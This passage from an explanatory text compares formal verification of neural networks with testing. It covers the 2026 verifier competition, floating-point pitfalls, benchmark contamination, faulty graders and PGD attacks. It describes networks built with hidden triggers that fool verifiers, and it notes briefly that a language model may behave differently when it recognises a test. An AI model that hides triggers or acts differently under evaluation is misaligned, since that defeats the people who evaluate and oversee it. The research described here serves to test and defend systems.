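Verifiers can also split the allowed range of an input, as we did with the six horizontal strips. Splitting inputs works well when only a few of them vary. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Other complete tools pass the whole problem to a general solver for logical or mixed-integer constraints.

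### Where the cost comes from

Bounds usually get looser as a network gets deeper. If each layer turns the pair (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), two layers turn it into (2a, 2b), so the true ranges double in width every two layers. Interval arithmetic doubles them at every layer, so after 20 layers its ranges are 1,024 times too wide. Linear formulas avoid this error because the terms cancel. But every undecided ReLU adds an error, which at z = 0 can be as large as −lu/(u − l). That is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 and 5 for a range from −10 to 10. Wider ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which leaves more units undecided.

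Splitting removes these errors, but each split replaces one subproblem with two. If every branch needs 30 splits, there are more than a billion subproblems at the bottom of the tree. A verifier's running time therefore depends heavily on how many undecided units matter to the result, and that number can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function. A tool called ReluSplitter makes a specification harder to prove by rewriting the network so that more of its units can switch, without changing the function it computes.

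Width also makes verification harder. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers came from *certified training*, which adjusts the weights to make a network easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, the standard network timed out on 6.6% of images and a wider one on 14.3%. The wider network labelled more unchanged images correctly (85.4% against 83.5%), but its *certified accuracy*, the share of images it classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust, was lower (60.3% against 66.0%). The extra timeouts may account for some of that difference.

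### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition is the broadest comparison of what verifiers can do. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools in the 2026 edition, whose main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one specification and a time limit. Participants chose between cloud machines of equal cost. Ten tools ran with one 24 GB A10G graphics card, and the other three used 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card. Most time limits were a few minutes or less, for example 20 seconds for a small text classifier and 100 seconds for many of the image classifiers.

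The organisers added up each tool's points for right and wrong answers on a benchmark, then rescaled the totals so that the best tool received 100. A benchmark of 18 instances therefore counted as much as one of 1,080. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Excluding safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny networks that made up almost a third of all instances, it solved 91%.

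| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
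| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 80% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for a network with 138 million parameters but did not resolve 77 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers are harder to bound with linear functions because they multiply computed quantities by each other and contain more kinds of curved functions than ReLU networks do. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, the tools found counterexamples in 36 instances and did not prove that any specification held.

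For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, the proposers first removed instances that simple bound propagation could already prove, so these percentages don't estimate how often verification succeeds on ordinary images. Kaulen's runs on unfiltered test sets had a much lower failure rate, with 5% of 60,000 tasks timing out, but they used networks trained for verification.

Kaulen also entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then bound propagation without branching. It proved 544 specifications, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The two tools had nearly equal results on malware classifiers, with 120 and 121 proofs. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Branching probably explains much of this difference, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card.

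The verifier Vibecheck came second. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 instances, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

All of these networks are small next to language models. Many developers don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so this comparison uses older ones. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (Brown and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), which makes them about 1,300 and 4,900 times the size of VGGNet16. The two networks in the ViT benchmark are transformers, like language models, but GPT-3 is more than two million times the size of the larger one. Even these small transformers had to be made easier to verify, so their designers used only two or three layers and replaced layer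 normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one.

### Proofs of average accuracy

Most of the competition's image benchmarks concern inputs near individual images. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over its entire input space. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has only 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 transformers.

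That would be infeasible for a larger input space, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Each of their proofs combines a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates accuracy with a record of running that calculation on a particular network. They measured a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs using mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. The transformers gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whatever received the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. Gross and colleagues derived a shortcut from this structure. The network is right on a sequence if it is right on every sequence that keeps the original's largest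 number and last number and fills the remaining places with copies of the largest number and at most one other number from the original. The calculation therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers, however long the sequence is.

Still shorter proofs go through pairs of numbers and assume the worst about everything else:

| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
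|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs and assume the worst about the rest | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding two bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs gave looser bounds, which Gross and colleagues attribute to compounding noise. A trained network contains small irregularities that no explanation covers, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. Bound propagation loosens over many layers for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate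 in practice, and suggest that future work might settle for heuristic arguments about the typical case.

The method has so far been applied under very favourable conditions. These transformers have about 8,300 parameters and a single attention layer, and a formula gives the right answer to their task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. That use remains valuable even if nobody manages to prove much about a large model.

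### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Verifiers normally prove something about an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so its results depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues give an example with three numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so a computer that adds 1 to 2^53 can get 2^53 back. Then (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1.

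A careful verifier allows for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If it adds the numbers in the second order, no rounding occurs, and it computes a sum of exactly 1, which is correct in exact arithmetic. But a computer that adds them in the other order outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's proved range. If the verifier had also used that order, its range would have been 0 to 2, which contains both results.

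Szász and colleagues call a method *practically sound* if its verdicts are right for the network as deployed. They prove that interval arithmetic has this property when it uses the same number format and the same order of additions as the deployed network. If the deployed network may add in any order, the bounds miss a possible output for some inputs and some orders used by the verifier. The deployed network's order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it can change between runs on parallel hardware.

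To show that this matters, they built adversarial versions of a classifier for handwritten digits. Each contains a hidden component that reacts to the number format or to the order of additions and then changes the network's answers. In harmless environments these networks were 98.11% accurate, and in the triggering ones 0.11%. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including several from the CROWN family. All ten missed the network that reacts to the number format, and all ten missed the hardest of the three that react to order. (That last network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, but some possible orders would trigger it.)

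Honestly trained networks are unlikely to contain numbers as extreme as these, so rounding should matter mainly when an output is very close to the threshold. The greater danger is a network from an untrusted supplier. One partial remedy is to fix the deployment environment completely and have the verifier reproduce it. A cruder one would be to widen the verifier's ranges by the textbook bound on the rounding error of a sum computed in any order, though this would produce more "unknown" verdicts.

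Testing has an advantage here because it can run the deployed program, but its results apply only to the settings tested. On the same graphics card, with the same library, one of the adversarial networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can have bugs even if the method behind it is sound. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "holds" on every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark. No participant found a counterexample to any instance, so no other tool could refute these results. They later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

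Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch such errors, using networks with known, hidden counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify chosen points by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the allowed regions. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted points that these attacks missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier that returns "holds" on any of these instances must be wrong.

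Three of the four tested tools made such errors, and the fourth, PyRAT, did not. The 2023 version of Marabou returned "holds" on 19 of 20 vision-transformer instances with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean. On one such network, each reported all nine false specifications as proven in one of its two modes. Both used the same software library, which handled average pooling as if the groups never overlapped or left gaps. Agreement between tools that share code is therefore weak evidence that their results are correct. The developers have since corrected the library.

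The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of SoundnessBench for the 2026 competition, where NeuralSAT received eight penalties on 60 instances and α,β-CROWN received one. On other benchmarks in the competition, a wrong "holds" result still goes unpenalized unless someone produces a counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark, the tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, which is a reason to wait for confirmation. Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision-transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, because its makers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples.

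One entrant, SobolBox, did not aim for soundness. It treats the network as a black box, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and returns "holds" if none of the values it finds violates the specification. It gave 204 such verdicts that nobody refuted. The organisers recorded two incorrect results for it, both on one benchmark, where its score fell to zero. A good search can apparently be right most of the time on networks with few inputs, but we can tell which of SobolBox's verdicts were right only from the sound tools' answers.

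Under the stricter counterexample rules of 2026, the competition judges proofs about a network in real arithmetic by running the network in floating-point arithmetic. Near the threshold, it can therefore reject a mathematically correct proof because of a valid counterexample. The organisers would eventually like tools to supply a checkable proof with every "holds" result. This would expose programming errors like Marabou's, but it would not remove the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic.

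### What the specification leaves out

Even a flawless proof establishes only what its specification states, which is often much less than people want to know. One of the competition's benchmarks, MetaRoom, concerns robots that must recognise indoor objects when the camera moves. Its specifications cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances and proved 93 of them, but a robot's camera moves much further than the specifications cover.

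The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to a question people care about, such as whether a chatbot recognises when someone is asking if it is human. Its makers generated rewordings of such questions, used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box around each question and its rewordings. The specification requires a small classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside every box, and much of a box may correspond to no sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

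Other benchmarks use a second neural network to define the allowed inputs. In one, a generator produces road images with a vehicle at a stated distance, and a proof covers the images that this generator can produce. No verifier in the competition checks whether these images resemble what a real camera would record. Similarly, benchmarks for controllers rely on models of physical motion, and the verifiers don't check whether those models match real motion.

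Defenders of verification can reply that a proof with stated assumptions still rules out more than any test does. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may move up or down by one level, there are up to 3^3072 allowed images, or about 10^1,466. A proof rules out failure on all of them, while tests can try only a tiny fraction. The assumptions are also written down, so other people can dispute them or check them by experiment.

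This reply is right about the inputs inside the specification. But the proof does not necessarily remove more of the risk in use, because the failures that matter may lie outside the specification. All 10^1,466 images look practically the same to a person. A few hundred photographs taken in fog are a negligible share of the possible images, but they may reveal a failure that the proof does not cover.

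## Why estimating average performance by sampling scales

Testing a network on a few hundred photographs can uncover a failure, and testing it on a few thousand can show how often it fails on similar photographs. The number of tests needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be, not on the number of parameters in the network or pixels in each photograph. This is the main reason testing scales to networks that no verifier can handle.

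### Hoeffding's bound

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from some distribution, runs the network on each, and gives every output a score from 0 to 1. Let μ be the network's true average score over the whole distribution, and let m be its average over the n tests. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that m misses μ by ε or more:

P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

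To prove the bound, let S be the sum of the n scores. If m exceeds μ by at least ε, then S − nμ is at least nε, so for any s > 0, exp(s(S − nμ)) is at least exp(snε). A positive random quantity reaches t times its mean with probability at most 1/t, so the chance of such an overestimate is at most the mean of exp(s(S − nμ)) divided by exp(snε). Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one per test, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) for any score between 0 and 1. This gives the bound exp(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for underestimates, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

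If the tester accepts a probability δ of missing by more than ε, solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For a precision of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400.

| Precision | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 738 | 2,902 |
| ±1 point | 18,445 | 72,544 |
| ±0.1 point | 1,844,440 | 7,254,329 |

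Extra confidence is cheap, but extra precision is expensive, because ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many tests.

The derivation does not involve weights, layers or pixels. It uses only the network's scores, and a score between 0 and 1 has bounded variance, whatever produces it. For the same reason, an opinion poll in a large country needs hardly more respondents than one in a small country.

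Each test takes longer on a larger network. If one run takes a thousand times as long, the whole estimate also takes a thousand times as long, whereas a verifier's work can double with every additional undecided ReLU. At a hundredth of a second per run, 18,445 tests take about three minutes on one machine.

A brute-force check of robustness would need far more tests. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can move up or down by a fixed amount, the box of allowed images has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. Even testing all of them would not prove that the network is safe inside the box. The network built earlier from a logical formula had positive outputs at all four corners of its square but an output of −1/2 in the middle. Verifiers avoid this enumeration, but they still have to account for every input in the box. The 18,445 tests only estimate how well the network does on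 average, which is an easier problem.

### What a tester does not need

Tests can run in parallel because none depends on another's result, so a hundred machines finish in about a hundredth of the time. This helps less when each test needs a physical robot and a person to reset the scene, so robot trials often include few tests.

The tester also doesn't need the weights. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested competitors' models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for leaked test answers by sending prompts and reading the replies. A verifier cannot analyze a model whose weights are secret.

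Finally, a tester doesn't need a formal specification, only an *oracle*, meaning anything that decides whether an output is right. For pictures of animals, people can supply the labels. For a coding task, the oracle may be a set of small programs that check the submitted code. Oracles like these take human work, and for small networks the labels may well cost more than the computing.

The bound depends on four assumptions, each of which has failed in practice: the draws are independent, nobody used the test set to build or choose the network, the oracle is correct, and the test inputs come from the *operational distribution*, the distribution of inputs the system receives in use.

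### Independent draws

Hoeffding's bound covers every possible distribution of scores, so it usually overestimates how many tests are needed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends a sharper approximation for tests of language models. Miller treats the n questions as random draws from an imaginary, infinite population of similar questions. If every answer is either right or wrong and the average score is m, the standard error is √(m(1 − m)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is m ± 1.96 standard errors. At an accuracy of 90%, a margin of one percentage point either way requires about 3,500 questions. HumanEval, a set of Python problems, has 164, so a score of 85% has a margin of about 5.5 points either way.

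This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the tenth question about that passage adds less information than the first about a new one. Miller corrects for this by adding, for every pair of questions in the same group, the product of their scores' deviations from the average. If the model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

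| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error assuming independence | Standard error allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

These standard errors are in percentage points and come from real results for Anthropic's models. On DROP, the correct margin of error is ±2.6 points, not ±0.9, so the 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

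Repeated answers to the same question do not count as answers to independent questions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

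Dependence can also help when comparing two models. If both answer the same questions, they tend to do badly on the same ones, so much of the random error from the choice of questions cancels in the difference between their scores. By Miller's formula, if the two models have equal standard errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be on separate sets of questions.

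### A test set that played no part in building the network

Hoeffding's bound applies to a network fixed before the tests are drawn. It extends to many networks fixed in advance, and the number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of networks. For k networks, replacing δ with δ/k ensures that all k estimates are simultaneously within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating the performance of a thousand networks to within one percentage point then takes about 53,000 tests, less than three times as many as for one network.

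Test scores can become misleading when people see a score, change the network and test again on the same inputs. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the danger with a cartoon about testing many colours of jelly bean for a link to acne until one colour passes the significance threshold by luck. For an extreme case, suppose a test has 18,445 yes-or-no questions and reports an exact score after every attempt. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can submit random answers, then flip one answer at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. After at most 18,446 attempts the score is 100%, but this person still does no better than guessing on new questions.

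Repeated use of a held-out set seems to do much less damage in ordinary research. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares two rankings in each of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set.

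Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks while varying settings such as the learning rate. In each run they trained 30 versions of a network, then compared the version that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but on CIFAR-10 both methods picked equally good versions in 48% of runs, nearly always the same one. For 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The rankings of the architectures barely changed as long as everyone tuned on the same data.

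This is good evidence about choosing among 30 random settings, and a check with 100 gave similar results for one network. It is weaker evidence about a long search in which each attempt builds on the previous score. One explanation for the mild effects is that researchers try far fewer different models than they could. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains Arora and Zhang's proposal to count the bits needed to describe a model to a well-informed referee who has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If 50 bits are always enough, there are at most 2^50 possible models. The bound for many networks then guarantees a precision of about two points on 50,000 test images, even if researchers used the scores to choose among those models.

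Selection matters more when developers can make many attempts and publish only the best. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by the votes of people who compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several variants privately and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

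### Test questions in the training data

A network's training data can also include the test, which researchers call *contamination*. Language models learn from huge collections of public text and code, and many tests are public.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code and must write a fix. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce parts of some problems or their original fixes word for word. An earlier clue was that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's hidden checks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it.

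Such examples prove exposure but don't show how much of a score is due to memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to measure this in four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question and the reference answer without having been given either. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

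When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, this model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted score may be too low, since a model might solve some leaked items without remembering them. But exact matching also misses items that a model remembers only loosely, so the adjusted score isn't a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy on fresh questions. Adding more questions from the same leaked test would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove the error caused by leakage.

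### A correct oracle

If the oracle grades a fraction q of the outputs wrongly, the measured accuracy can be off by as much as q, however many tests there are. In SWE-bench Verified, each fix has to pass a set of hidden checks taken from the original project. Three engineers reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some checks required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others tested for features it omitted.

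A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress. The research institute Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. The audit concentrated on tasks that o3 failed, where overly strict checks would turn up, so it would mostly have missed checks lenient enough to pass a wrong fix.

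OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each of them. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks, while a separate review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks. This time the faults included lenient checks, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

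The errors therefore went in both directions. Leading models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound. A model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken, through lenient checks, lucky guesses or memory. The errors from lenient and strict checks may not cancel out, so correcting the score would require reviewing each task.

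### The distribution that matters

A test score estimates performance on the distribution the tests were drawn from, but the network may be used on a different one. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on the kind of input tested, but 10% of the inputs in use are of a kind missing from the test. Its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, and the tests cannot narrow that range.

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a test set can change the distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they also used photographs from a similar period and hired workers through the same online marketplace. Classifiers were still less accurate on the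 new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

Chance cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because with 10,000 new ImageNet photographs the margin of error is at most about one percentage point. There is also evidence against overfitting to the old test sets, which had been reused for a decade. Newer models generally lost less accuracy than older ones, even though their developers had had more opportunity to tune on the old tests. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early convolutional network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, but they consider a difference between the old and new images more likely.

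Their experiments with the selection of images support this. They had asked at least ten workers whether each photograph showed the object in its label, and they used the share who said yes to build three test sets from the same pool:

| Selection of the new ImageNet photographs | Average share of workers who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
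| At least 70% acceptance | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most widely accepted photographs | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet the average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them.

The matching in the first row had a subtle flaw, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced to the small number of workers per image. Some photographs in the new set had got high acceptance rates by luck, so those rates overstated how easy they were to recognise. This happened more often in the new pool because it contained more confusing photographs. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the replacements. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop, give or take 1.5, remained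 unexplained, so most of the drop came from the new test set being harder than its makers realised.

Small changes to tasks still affect recent models' scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment by Lo and Lo (2026), who altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updated the checks to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, these drops are uncertain by several points. The altered tasks may be harder, or the models may have been familiar with the originals, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Either way, if users bring new tasks that resemble the altered ones, a developer should expect performance closer to the lower scores. A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

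### What a held-out score supports

If all four premises hold, an average score of 92% over 18,445 tests supports the claim that this network's true average score on inputs from the tested distribution, as graded by this oracle, is between 91% and 93%. The method used to compute this interval produces one that misses the true average at most 5% of the time.

The claim implies nothing about the worst case, even if the score is 100%. The narrow spike added to the two-unit network earlier would almost certainly escape all 18,445 random tests. The resulting estimate of 100% would be very accurate as an average, even though the network violates its specification. (A perfect score does limit the failure probability, and special methods can estimate very small ones.)

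Image classifiers do have inputs like this. Recht and colleagues point out that models resist random changes to an image much better than changes carefully tuned to fool them. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find the tuned changes, so a tester has to search for them, using the network's outputs or gradients to choose each new input.

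## Estimating robustness by attack

Random tests nearly always miss a carefully tuned change to an image, because the effects of random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out. For example, let f(x) = w·x + b be a linear classifier, where x is a 28 by 28 greyscale image, each of the 784 weights in w is +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) determines the class. Suppose f(x) = 200ε for some image, and the specification allows each pixel to change by at most ε.

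An attacker can lower every pixel with weight +1 by ε and raise every pixel with weight −1 by ε. Each change lowers the output by ε, so together they lower it by 784ε, almost four times the amount needed to change the class. The attacker can find these changes in one step, because the gradient of f (the list of its slopes with respect to each pixel) is w.

Suppose a tester changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. The total effect on the output averages zero and has a standard deviation of ε·√(784/3), or about 16ε. The class changes only if the total effect reaches −200ε, more than 12 standard deviations below the average. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this is below 10^−11, and the true value is far smaller. Even at 10^−11, a tester running a million random tests per second would wait more than a day, on average, for the first failure.

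The problem gets worse with more inputs, because the worst-case effect grows with the number of inputs, while the typical random effect grows only with the square root of that number. The worst case is about 48 times the standard deviation of the random effect for 784 pixels, and about 672 times for a photograph made of 150,528 numbers.

A ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern, so small changes to its input can add up much as they do in a linear model. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, its accuracy is 0.0%.

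### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It uses a loss L that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score, and looks for an allowed image with a high loss. With the ℓ∞ distance it works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random allowed image near it.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every pixel value.
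3. Raise each pixel by a step size η if its slope is positive, and lower it by η if its slope is negative.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range of brightness, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. If the network now gives a wrong class, return the image as a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the budget of steps runs out.

Each round computes x_new = P(x + η·sign(∇L(x))), where P is the projection in step 4. The attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be a better name. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack of 100 steps therefore takes a fixed multiple of the compute needed for a single run, however large the network is, so attacks scale to networks that verifiers can't handle.

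The *empirical robust accuracy* of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the attacks find no counterexample. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, and an attack finds counterexamples for 4,000 of those. These 4,000 images are not robust, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the counterexamples. The remaining 5,000 include every robust image, but may also include some whose counterexamples the attack missed. The empirical robust accuracy of 50% is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

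Running a further attack can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged. It may break some of the 5,000 surviving images, but it can't undo the 4,000 counterexamples already found. (A new attack may break fewer images than the old one when run alone, so testers count an image as broken if any attack breaks it.)

### Gradient masking

PGD fails when the gradients don't lead it towards the counterexamples, a problem known as *gradient masking*. It occurs even in the two-unit network f(x) = 0.9 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), which is supposed to stay positive on the unit square but falls to −0.1 along the right-hand edge. An attacker tries to lower f, and the result depends on where the search starts:

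| Units on at the starting point | Gradient of f | Where the search ends | f there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | At the starting point | 0.9 |
| Only ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | −0.1 |
| Only ReLU(x1 − x2) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.1 |
| Both | (−2, 0) | On the right-hand edge | −0.1 |

Both units are off on a quarter of the square, so the output is flat there. A search that starts in that quarter never moves, and it misses the failures that exist elsewhere. The attack therefore succeeds from a random starting point with probability 75%, compared with 5.25% for a single random test. The chance that five random starts all land in the flat quarter is 1 in 1,024.

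Restarts don't help if the function is flat almost everywhere. Suppose a developer rounds f up to the next multiple of 0.1. Rounding up keeps positive outputs positive and leaves the others non-positive, so the network fails on exactly the same inputs as before. But its output is now a staircase, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. PGD cannot move from any starting point, and a tester who relied on it might report that the developer had fixed the network.

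An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by running the real network forwards but leaving out the rounding when computing gradients. This is called *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. With BPDA, the search again reaches the edge from three quarters of the square.

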